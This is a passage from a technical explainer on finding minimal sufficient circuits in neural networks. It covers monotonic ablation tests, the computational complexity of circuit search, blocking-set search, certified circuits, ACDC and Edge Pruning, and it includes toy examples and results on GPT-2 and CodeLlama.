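- Mixing values from different inputs always gives an allowed replacement. If one component takes its value from one input and another component takes its value from a second input, some input in the patching domain must produce that same combination.

A component added to the circuit keeps its value on the tested input instead of taking a replacement value. Under these conditions, that value was already one of the allowed replacements, so the larger circuit is tested only in cases that the smaller one has already passed.

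The model p − q + r shows why it matters whether replacement values can come from different inputs. If p and q always take their replacement values from the same input, they cancel, so r alone passes. Adding q to the circuit makes it fail, because p's replacement no longer matches q's value. If p and q can take values from different inputs, they don't cancel reliably, so r alone fails too. The test becomes monotonic because it now rejects r alone, which passed only because p and q cancelled.

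The mixing condition is hard to meet in a deep network. Later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones, so an early component's value on one prompt and a late component's value on another often form a combination that no single prompt produces. Most published circuit searches also use a limited set of replacement values, and their results don't have this guarantee.

### When the minimal set is unique

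A smallest sufficient set always exists if the full model passes the test for sufficiency. The model automatically passes if the test requires a circuit to match it, but it might fail a test with a fixed standard, such as 90% accuracy.

Every sufficient set contains a subset-minimal sufficient set. Any of its sufficient subsets with the fewest components, counting the set itself as a subset, is subset-minimal.

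Let N be the set of components that appear in every sufficient set. There is only one subset-minimal sufficient set exactly when N is sufficient.

To prove this, first suppose that N is sufficient. Every sufficient set contains N, so no smaller set is sufficient, and N is subset-minimal. Any other sufficient set contains N plus at least one other element, so it isn't subset-minimal.

Suppose instead that there is only one subset-minimal set, M. Every sufficient set contains a subset-minimal set, which must be M, so the intersection N contains all of M. M is itself sufficient, so N contains nothing outside M. Therefore N equals M, and N is sufficient.

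This proof doesn't require a monotonic test. In the toy model, every sufficient set contains c, and {a, c} and {b, c} have nothing else in common, so N = {c}. Since c alone isn't sufficient, the toy model has more than one subset-minimal set.

A unique cardinally minimal set is a weaker finding. The XOR network has only one, {v₁}, but it also has four other subset-minimal sets, each pairing v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅ and none containing v₁. Proving that {v₁} is the single smallest circuit therefore doesn't show that v₁ is necessary for the network's behavior.

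With a monotonic test, checking whether the subset-minimal set is unique takes only n + 1 tests for a model with n components. Huang and colleagues show that a component belongs to every sufficient set exactly when removing it from the full set makes the test fail. Finding these components therefore takes n tests. One more test checks whether they are sufficient on their own, which is true exactly when the subset-minimal set is unique. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, that would be 145 tests.

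This shortcut can give the wrong answer when the test isn't monotonic. Removing v₂ from the full XOR network makes the network fail the test, so v₂ looks necessary, but {v₁} passes without v₂. Researchers who ablate one component at a time can make the same mistake in a real model if they remove a component that was offsetting the effect of another.

Comparing two known circuits can also narrow down where a unique minimal set could be. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues report two circuits in GPT-2 that solve IOI with 100% accuracy but share only 96 of their 2,351 combined edges. Any unique subset-minimal circuit under that test would have to lie within those 96 edges.

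### How many minimal sets there can be

The number of minimal sets can grow very quickly with the amount of duplication. Suppose that a model has k separate jobs, all of them necessary, and two interchangeable components for each job:

min(1, a₁ + b₁) × min(1, a₂ + b₂) × … × min(1, aₖ + bₖ).

A minimal set includes one component from each pair. There are two choices for each job, so there are 2ᵏ minimal sets. With 10 jobs there are 1,024, and with 20 jobs there are more than a million. They all have k components, so they are all cardinally minimal too. Two of them can have no components in common, if one uses every a and the other uses every b.

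A model can have several minimal sets even without exact copies. Huang and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1, and ignores a fourth. When all four features are 1, the minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and no feature appears in all of them.

This kind of voting can produce more minimal sets than pairs of duplicates. Twenty components in 10 duplicate pairs give 1,024 minimal sets. If the behavior instead needs any 10 of the 20, there are 184,756 minimal sets, the most possible for 20 components.

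### Three answers to what explains the behavior

When there are several minimal sets, a researcher could reasonably report any one of them, the components in all of them, or the components in at least one. Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it is in every minimal set, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none.

| What the researcher reports | Toy model | XOR network |
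|---|---|---|
| One minimal set | {a, c} or {b, c} | {v₁}, or one of four pairs |
| The intersection of the minimal sets | {c} | Empty |
| The union of the minimal sets | {a, b, c} | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |

A single minimal set can leave out parts that work just as well as the ones it includes. The intersection of all minimal sets contains only the parts with no substitute. In the toy model it omits a and b, although the model needs one of them, and in the XOR network it is empty.

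The word "necessary" can also cause confusion. Adolfi and colleagues describe a necessary circuit as the neurons shared by all minimal sufficient circuits, but formally define it as a set that overlaps every sufficient circuit. In the toy model, {a, b} meets the formal definition because every sufficient set contains a or b, though neither component is necessary on its own. The formal definition is more useful for disabling the behavior, since removing both a and b is certain to disable it.

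If the test is monotonic and only the pass or fail result matters, the union of all the minimal sets is the smallest circuit that is complete as Wang and colleagues defined it. If the full model still passes after losing some components, it still contains a whole minimal set. The union also contains that set after the same loss, so it passes too. A circuit that leaves out some member of a minimal set M can't be complete. Removing all of the circuit's components outside M leaves it with only part of M, so it fails, while the full model still has all of M after the same removal and passes.

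Without monotonicity, the union of minimal sufficient sets may not be sufficient. For example, if p, q and r each equal x, the model p − q + r outputs x. Both {p} and {r} are minimal sufficient sets because each also outputs x, but their union {p, r} outputs 2x.

The union also doesn't show which components can replace each other. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) address this in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* with an example about college admissions. A classifier admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades aren't high. Either his previous application or his work experience is enough alongside the exam, so there are two minimal reasons for admitting him, and the exam is in both. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but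 she hasn't applied before and has no work experience, so there is only one minimal reason for admitting her.

Darwiche and Hirth say an applicant was admitted "because" of certain characteristics only when there is a single minimal reason, as there is for Susan. For Greg, who has more than one, they give what they call the complete reason, which joins all the minimal reasons with "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and has either applied before or worked.

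The toy model has the same structure, and its complete reason is "c and (a or b)". A complete reason can be much shorter than a list of minimal sets. For the model with k duplicated jobs, "(a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂) and …" contains each of the 2k components once, while a full list would have 2ᵏ entries.

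## What exact search costs, and what can be guaranteed

GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to test them all, but that alone doesn't prove that the smallest one is hard to find. The number of ways to link towns by road also grows exponentially with the number of towns, yet a simple algorithm quickly finds the cheapest network. Adolfi and colleagues use this example, known as the minimum spanning tree problem, to warn against judging a problem's difficulty by its number of candidate solutions. They used computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, to find out whether circuit search also has a fast algorithm.

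### How researchers classify hard problems

Computer scientists generally consider a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They describe harder problems with these terms:

- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which there is a fast way to check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself.
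- Σ₂ (Sigma-2) is a class above NP. Its typical question is whether some choice works in every possible case, so even checking one choice can be hard.
- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the explosive growth in work depends only on one quantity, such as the number of layers, and the work is manageable when that quantity is small.
- A problem is inapproximable if no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer close to the best one.

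The hardness results below depend on unproved conjectures that most researchers believe. The main one is P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layers of neurons like the MLP blocks in a transformer. They treated each neuron as a component and deleted everything outside the circuit, which amounts to zero ablation. In their basic problem, the searcher starts with a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that produces the network's output on that input.

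Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but finding a small one is NP-complete. The proof shows that a fast way to find small circuits would also quickly solve the clique problem, a famous hard problem of deciding whether a group of people includes k who all know each other.

The proof turns the group into a network with an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are active. The output neuron is active only if the number of active pair neurons is at least k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs among k people.

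When k = 3, the output needs three active pair neurons. Three pairs of acquaintances involve at least three people, and exactly three only if those three all know each other. So the network has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons (the input, three people, three pairs and the output) exactly when the group contains three mutual acquaintances. For large k, no known algorithm can quickly determine, for every group, whether it contains k mutual acquaintances.

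This network always has four layers, and all its connection weights are 0 or 1, so restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't make it tractable. Looking only for small circuits doesn't either. Trying every set of u neurons in a network of n takes roughly nᵘ tests, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's size. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, but only because all 2ⁿ subsets can be tested when the network is very small.

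If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂-complete, so researchers can't expect to translate it efficiently into a logic puzzle for a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a type of program that can solve many large puzzles in practice. They can do this for the one-input problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a dataset and then fail on other inputs, since testing a fixed set of prompts addresses only the easier problem.

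Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close as the user likes in percentage terms. These results don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

Counting circuits would show whether a small circuit is unique and how likely a search is to find one by chance. Counting them for one input is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. A fast counting algorithm could also be used to solve every problem in NP and Σ₂ quickly.

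| Problem | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
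| Find a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits within a size limit | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"Open" marks questions that Adolfi and colleagues left unanswered in 2025. They also left open how well a fast algorithm could approximate the smallest subset-minimal circuit. If the test is monotonic, the greedy guarantee in the previous section answers one of the questions marked "Open", because each test on one input takes a single run of the network. Zero ablation often isn't monotonic, so this doesn't answer the question in general.

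The search is hard for activation patching as well as zero ablation. Adolfi and colleagues study the task of finding a small set of neurons whose values on one input, when copied into the network's runs on other inputs, make it give the first input's output. This task, too, is NP-complete when the other inputs are a fixed list.

### The same problem for inputs

Researchers had already studied a similar problem about a classifier's input features. They call a set of features a sufficient reason if it guarantees the classifier's decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for the rejection, because nothing else about the paper could change the decision.

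The difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason depends on the model. For a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its features with a threshold, the search takes polynomial time because it only has to pick the features that contribute most. The problem is NP-complete for a generalized form of decision tree and Σ₂-complete for a multilayer perceptron.

For a multilayer perceptron, finding a small sufficient reason is harder than finding a small circuit for one input, because a proposed answer is harder to check. One run is enough to check a circuit, but a sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the remaining features. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, which means that one counterexample refutes the proposed reason, but there is no known fast way to rule out all counterexamples.

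*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines which inputs a system can lose without changing any of its decisions. If the system can receive every combination of input values, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep, but checking whether a single input is removable is still coNP-complete when a compact circuit computes the decisions. If some combinations never occur, there can be several minimal sets, and choosing one within a size limit is Σ₂-complete.

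For example, Simas describes a controller that has two hazard sensors and must choose between braking, steering and continuing. Either sensor is enough if the two always agree, but the controller needs both if they can disagree.

Simas also tests a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct test images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction, but reproducing them over all 4.3 billion possible images takes 15. The larger check was feasible because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a range of images with the same prediction, so the check can compare leaves instead of individual images.

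### What greedy searches can find

To find a quasi-minimal circuit, which needs only one component whose removal makes it fail, Adolfi and colleagues use a binary search:

1. Put the components in any order and consider removing them one after another. This gives a sequence of circuits that starts with the full model, which passes, and ends with an empty circuit, which fails.
2. Test the circuit halfway along the sequence.
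3. If it passes, continue with the second half of the sequence. If it fails, continue with the first half.
4. Stop at two neighboring circuits where the larger passes and the smaller fails. The larger one is quasi-minimal, and the component that separates them is its breaking point.

This search takes about log₂ n tests for n components, or 8 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 15 for its 32,491 edges, but the result can include unnecessary components. In the toy model, min(1, a + b) × c, removing components in the order a, b, c, d leaves {b, c, d}, even though d is useless. If c comes first, the search returns the whole model, because removing c breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose an order that favors smaller circuits.

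Adolfi and colleagues also use quasi-minimality to explain how greedy searches behave in practice. The automated search by Conmy and colleagues tests connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why the method sometimes gives interesting results, and also why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts, fail on new inputs and vary with the settings.

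Greedy search is better in one respect than this explanation suggests, because with a monotonic test its circuits have no superfluous parts. The hardness proofs don't rule this out, since they are about finding circuits within a size limit, which a greedy search doesn't have to meet.

### Whether the worst case describes trained networks

The hardness results show only that any fast algorithm would fail on some networks. A network built to encode a clique problem is designed to be hard to search, and trained networks may be much easier. For example, the structure of Simas's decision tree makes it practical to run a check that would otherwise take a great deal of computation.

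Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but they defend worst-case analysis because researchers know too little about that structure to rely on it. They also say the evidence so far counts against such structure, since fast searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

That evidence is indirect, because a search can return a bad circuit when the researcher chooses an unsuitable ablation or metric, even if good circuits are easy to find. Comparing fast and exact searches on trained networks small enough for exact search would be more informative.

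Redundancy is one kind of structure that could make the search easier, because a search is more likely to find a circuit when many circuits produce the same behavior. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that each of those circuits is then a competing explanation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Another way to avoid the worst case is to search a small part of the network exhaustively. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this works for checking robustness, meaning whether removing any k neurons from a chosen group leaves the output unchanged. The computation grows exponentially only with the size of the group. Similarly, He and colleagues tested every subset of 14 influential heads. However, this approach can't find anything outside the chosen group.

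### Finding a smallest circuit from its blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues describe an exact search that can avoid testing most circuits by using blocking sets. A set of components is blocking if every circuit that leaves out the whole set fails. When the test is monotonic, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full model makes the model fail.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set. With a monotonic test, the hitting sets are exactly the sufficient circuits, for two reasons:

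- Every sufficient circuit is a hitting set. If a sufficient circuit had no member of some blocking set, the full model would still contain that circuit after losing the blocking set. It would therefore still pass, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.
- Every hitting set is a sufficient circuit. If a hitting set failed the test, then removing everything else from the model would make the model fail. Everything else would therefore be a blocking set, and the hitting set would have no member of it.

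The smallest hitting set is therefore a cardinally minimal circuit. Conversely, the smallest set that overlaps every sufficient circuit is the smallest blocking set, which is the fewest components whose removal disables the behavior.

The toy model has two minimal blocking sets, {c} and {a, b}. A hitting set must contain c and at least one of a and b, so the smallest hitting sets are {a, c} and {b, c}.

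The algorithm finds blocking sets in order of size:

1. Remove each component from the full model on its own, and record those whose removal makes it fail.
2. Compute a smallest set that hits every blocking set recorded so far.
3. Test that set as a circuit. If it passes, it is a smallest sufficient circuit, and the search ends.
4. If it fails, repeat the process with pairs of components, then triples and so on, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set.

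On the toy model, the first step takes four tests and finds one blocking set, {c}. The smallest hitting set is then {c}, which fails as a circuit. Of the three pairs without c, {a, b}, {a, d} and {b, d}, only {a, b} is blocking. The smallest hitting sets are now {a, c} and {b, c}. The solver returns one of them, and either passes. The search takes nine tests, while testing every subset would take 16. It returns only one of the two smallest circuits, so it doesn't show whether the answer is unique.

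The search is useful even if it stops early. Every sufficient circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set found so far, so the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit. If the bound is 12 and a greedy search has found a sufficient circuit with 14 components, that circuit is at most two components larger than necessary. If the greedy circuit also has 12 components, no sufficient circuit is smaller.

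The problem is still hard with this method, because finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, although modern solvers often do it quickly. The number of sets to test also grows rapidly with their size. Redundancy makes this worse. If ten interchangeable components can each do a necessary job, the blocking set for that job contains all ten, and GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion sets of ten heads.

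### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

A circuit may pass on the tested inputs but fail on others very close to them. Hadad and colleagues also address this problem, using a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous range. The verifier bounds the possible values layer by layer, and splits the range into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose.

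Their test from the previous section combines two properties, which the verifier can also certify separately:

- A circuit is input-robust if it matches the full model, within the tolerance, for every input in a small neighborhood around the test inputs. In an image, the neighborhood allows each pixel to change by a small amount.
- A circuit is patching-robust if it matches for every replacement value that inputs in a neighborhood could produce.

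To check input robustness, the method joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. For patching robustness, one copy of the network runs on the varying input and passes its activations to the ablated components in the circuit's copy.

They compared two versions of greedy removal on networks that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that helps guide a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The sampling version removed a component if the circuit still matched the model on a batch of three inputs. The certified version removed a component only if the verifier could prove a match throughout the neighborhood. Both used zero ablation. The table gives average times and circuit sizes, and the share of the sampling version's circuits that later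 proved input-robust.

| Network | Components | Sampling: time | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Certified: time | Certified: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

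The certified circuits were all robust because the search never accepted a removal without proof. Most of the circuits found by sampling failed on some input that was almost the same as one they had passed. The certified circuits avoided this with only a few extra components on average, but finding them took thousands of times longer.

The small difference in size depends on a small neighborhood. When Hadad and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, almost the whole network. None of the circuits found by the sampling version were robust over that range.

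Circuits found with ordinary ablation also often failed the patching test. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 33.3% of those found with mean ablation were patching-robust, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The certified search took about 5,400 seconds per circuit and kept about 66 of the 72 filters, roughly as many as the zero-ablation and mean-ablation searches.

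Patching robustness is less demanding than it may sound, because the replacement values come from inputs very similar to the original and so keep much of the information that an ablation normally removes. On MNIST, the certified circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits found with zero ablation and 19 for those found with mean ablation. In a later experiment that tested both kinds of robustness together, one search ended with an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

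That later experiment also included the blocking-set search, run on 50 MNIST images with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of verifier queries, which the researchers spread over 14 parallel processes. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound on size, and none was smaller. In some runs, the hitting set also passed the test. The greedy circuits that matched the bound and the hitting sets that passed are the smallest possible for the chosen test if the test is monotonic, which depends on the mixing condition described in the previous section.

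### How many tests each search needs

The searches differ greatly in how many circuits they test. The table gives the maximum number each could need to test for n components, with GPT-2 small's 144 heads as an example.

| Search | Number of tests | With 144 heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 8 | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | 144 | Subset-minimal if the test is monotonic |
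| Repeated greedy passes | n(n + 1)/2 | 10,440 | Locally minimal |
| Blocking sets of up to three components | About n³/6 | About 498,000 | With a monotonic test, a lower bound on size, and sometimes a smallest circuit |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | About 2 × 10⁴³ | Cardinally minimal |

The time each test takes also matters. On CIFAR-10, one certified greedy pass took about 2,970 seconds for 72 tests, or 41 seconds each. At that rate, a pass over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take more than 15 days. It would actually take much longer, if it worked at all, because verification becomes harder as networks grow, and Hadad and colleagues' MNIST network has only 10,479 parameters. They also list transformers among the major remaining challenges for verifiers.

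For larger models, researchers usually have to report the smallest circuit they found without proving that no smaller one exists. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in models based on maps of animals' neural connections, describes its circuit sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal". It also notes that sufficient circuits are generally not unique, so a search that finds a different circuit from a published one hasn't necessarily failed.

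## Removing connections by trial, and learning which to remove

When an exact search would take too much computation, researchers need another way to choose among GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. They can test each edge in turn and delete those that make little difference, or attach an adjustable gate to every edge and train all the gates together. Neither method guarantees the smallest circuit, but both run the partly ablated model throughout the search, so the choice of what to remove next depends on what has already been removed.

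### Testing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies the prompts, their corrupted versions and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start with the full graph as the current circuit, and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
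3. At each node, try removing one incoming edge. To do this, give the node the sender's stored corrupted value instead of its current one.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced circuit. If it rises by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

If G is the full model, H is the current circuit and D is the average KL divergence, the algorithm removes edge e when

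D(G‖H∖{e}) − D(G‖H) < τ.

The algorithm works backward, so by the time it reaches a node, it has already determined which later components still use that node's output. If none do, removing the node's incoming edges has no effect, and the algorithm removes them all.

Like any greedy removal method, ACDC can find different circuits depending on the order in which it tests edges. To run it on the toy model, min(1, a + b) × c, suppose each of the four components has one edge to the output, so the algorithm can test those edges in any order. The output is a single number instead of a set of probabilities, so squared error can replace KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.5.

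| Step | Trying a first | Trying b first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without a, the output is 1: remove a | Without b, the output is 1: remove b |
| 2 | Without b, the output is 0: keep b | Without a, the output is 0: keep a |
| 3 | Without c, the output is 0: keep c | Without c, the output is 0: keep c |
| 4 | Without d, the output is 1: remove d | Without d, the output is 1: remove d |
| Result | {b, c} | {a, c} |

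Conmy and colleagues saw the same behavior in a tiny transformer they built to contain an OR gate. Its MLP block needed a signal from only one of two attention heads. ACDC removed the edge from the first head it tested and kept the edge from the other.

### What ACDC found and how long it took

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviors that other researchers had already traced by hand. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

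ACDC also helped a research team study a less well understood behavior, in which GPT-2 small should continue "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The team ran ACDC on a graph with separate nodes for each important token position. The resulting circuit passed much of its information through an MLP block at the word "is", which doesn't indicate gender by itself. The team then checked the attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model and found that they fit the circuit.

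ACDC's main drawback is the time it takes to test every edge separately. The IOI run took only 8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), but it used a simplified graph that didn't separate each head's query, key and value inputs. Some larger runs took several hours. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about 5 hours to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while methods that estimate the effects from gradients took less than 10 seconds.

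More prompts also make each test slower. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small, it took 5.2 hours with 200 IOI prompts and 11.3 hours with 400. At the 200-prompt rate, testing the 3.87 million edges of CodeLlama-13B would take about 26 days, even if it ran as fast as GPT-2 small, which has about a hundredth as many parameters.

Bhaskar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ACDC could not scale to models with billions of parameters. Makou and colleagues have since used it to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The largest of these has 1.4 billion parameters, still far fewer than the models people use every day.

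### Where one-at-a-time removal goes wrong

The threshold largely determines the size of the circuit, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at two thresholds on the small model that completes Python documentation:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
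| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The higher threshold gave a circuit that closely resembles the one found by hand. But both small circuits have a negative logit difference, so on average they favor a wrong argument name. The larger circuit does the task well but has more than seven times as many edges to interpret.

The trade-off is similar on IOI. The nine-head circuit lacks the negative name mover heads. ACDC recovered them at a τ of about 0.004, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

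The threshold also limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If ACDC removes 1,000 edges and each removal raises the divergence by 0.01, the final divergence is 10, even though each increase is below a threshold of τ = 0.02. Researchers therefore have to test the finished circuit separately.

An edge can also become unnecessary after ACDC has decided to keep it. Suppose τ is 0.1, and the divergence rises by 0.11 without edge e, by 0.09 without edge f, and by 0.12 without both. ACDC tests e first and keeps it, then removes f. Removing e would now add only 0.03, but ACDC doesn't go back to check.

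ACDC also fails when components cancel each other, as does any search that removes one part at a time. In the earlier model p − q + r, ACDC with a low threshold keeps all three components, although r alone is enough.

The order in which connections are visited affects the result in real models as well as toy ones. Conmy and colleagues usually went from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within each layer. On a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, they got better results by reversing the order of heads within each layer. Head numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody could have known in advance which order would work better.

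### Replacing decisions with gates

Learned-mask methods avoid making a final decision about one edge at a time. They give each component or edge a gate z, which is 1 when the part is fully active and 0 when it is fully ablated. During training, z can also take values in between. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the gates to reduce a loss of the form

(difference from the full model) + λ × (number of open gates).

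A larger λ puts more pressure on the search to close gates.

Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced an early version, Subnetwork Probing, in 2021. They looked for a small part of a model that still held certain linguistic information, which they read out with a simple classifier called a probe. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuit search by dropping the probe and using KL divergence to measure the difference from the full model. They also changed what a gate does. Instead of shrinking a component's output toward zero, a gate now mixes its current value with its value on the corrupted prompt:

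z × (current value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

This version has one gate per component, so the circuit includes every edge between the components it keeps. Conmy and colleagues obtained circuits of different sizes by repeating the training with values of λ from 0.01 to 250.

On the toy model, the loss could be

(1 − min(1, z_a + z_b) × z_c)² + λ(z_a + z_b + z_c + z_d).

With λ = 0.1, the circuit {a, c} has a loss of 0.2, {a, b, c} has a loss of 0.3, and the empty circuit has a loss of 1. Minimizing the loss therefore selects one of the smallest sufficient sets. With λ = 0.6, the loss for {a, c} rises to 1.2, and the empty circuit has the lowest loss. So λ needs tuning, much like ACDC's threshold.

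Partly open gates create another difficulty. If the gates for a and b are both at 0.5 and c is fully open, the output is still 1 and the loss is still 0.2, so minimizing the loss does not select between a and b. Rounding the gates at the end would either keep both components or remove both, and removing both breaks the circuit.

When either a or b alone is enough to make the output 1, training with random gates favors keeping just one of them, though which one depends on chance. Each gate is either open or closed on any given run, with a probability that training adjusts. If a and b are each open half the time, independently of each other, both are closed in a quarter of the runs, and the output is then 0. If a is always open and b is always closed, the average number of open gates is the same, but the output is always 1.

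### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues developed Edge Pruning, which puts a gate on every edge. Component i receives the input

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where the sum runs over all earlier components j, yⱼ is a component's current output, and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Each component now receives its own mixture, so the model can't use a single residual stream for all of them. It has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

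Each gate gets its value from a trainable number, log α, and a random number u between 0 and 1, which changes at every training step:

s = σ(⅔ log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range slightly, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate is fully closed whenever s is below 1/12 and fully open whenever s is above 11/12. For example, when u is 0.5, the gate is open if log α is 3, closed if it is −3, and at 0.5 if it is 0. Researchers call the resulting distribution of gate values the hard concrete distribution.

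The researcher chooses a target t for the share of edges to remove. If q is the share that the gates currently remove, the loss is

KL divergence + λ₁(t − q) + λ₂(t − q)².

Training adjusts the gates to lower this loss, but it also raises λ₁ and λ₂ while the circuit is larger than the target. Bhaskar and colleagues increased t gradually from 0. Because training usually settled slightly below the target, they sometimes set t above 1, which no circuit can reach, to close more gates.

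Removing enough edges was difficult with edge gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component a gate that can close all of the component's outgoing edges at once. After training, they rounded every gate to 0 or 1 and tested the resulting circuit on prompts not used in the search. Separate test prompts are important because training can fit the gates to peculiarities of the prompts it uses.

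Bhaskar and colleagues' runs on GPT-2 small took 46 minutes on one GPU with 200 IOI prompts and 51 minutes with 100,000. Using more prompts adds little time because the number of training steps is fixed. The resulting circuits matched the model much more closely than ACDC's circuits of the same size.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They searched for one circuit using prompts with only an instruction, and another using prompts with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

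| Prompt | Edges kept | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Three examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's 3.87 million edges and are almost as accurate as the full model. But they give a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten, so comparing accuracy alone overstates how closely they match it.

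The two circuits share 653 edges. With only those edges, the model reaches 72.5% accuracy when given the instruction and 68.25% when given the examples, which suggests that it handles both kinds of prompt in partly the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only a small region of the larger circuit, where two attention heads seem to combine "and" or "or" with the values on either side. They acknowledge that circuits with more than 1,000 edges remain hard to interpret.

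### DiscoGP and standalone circuits

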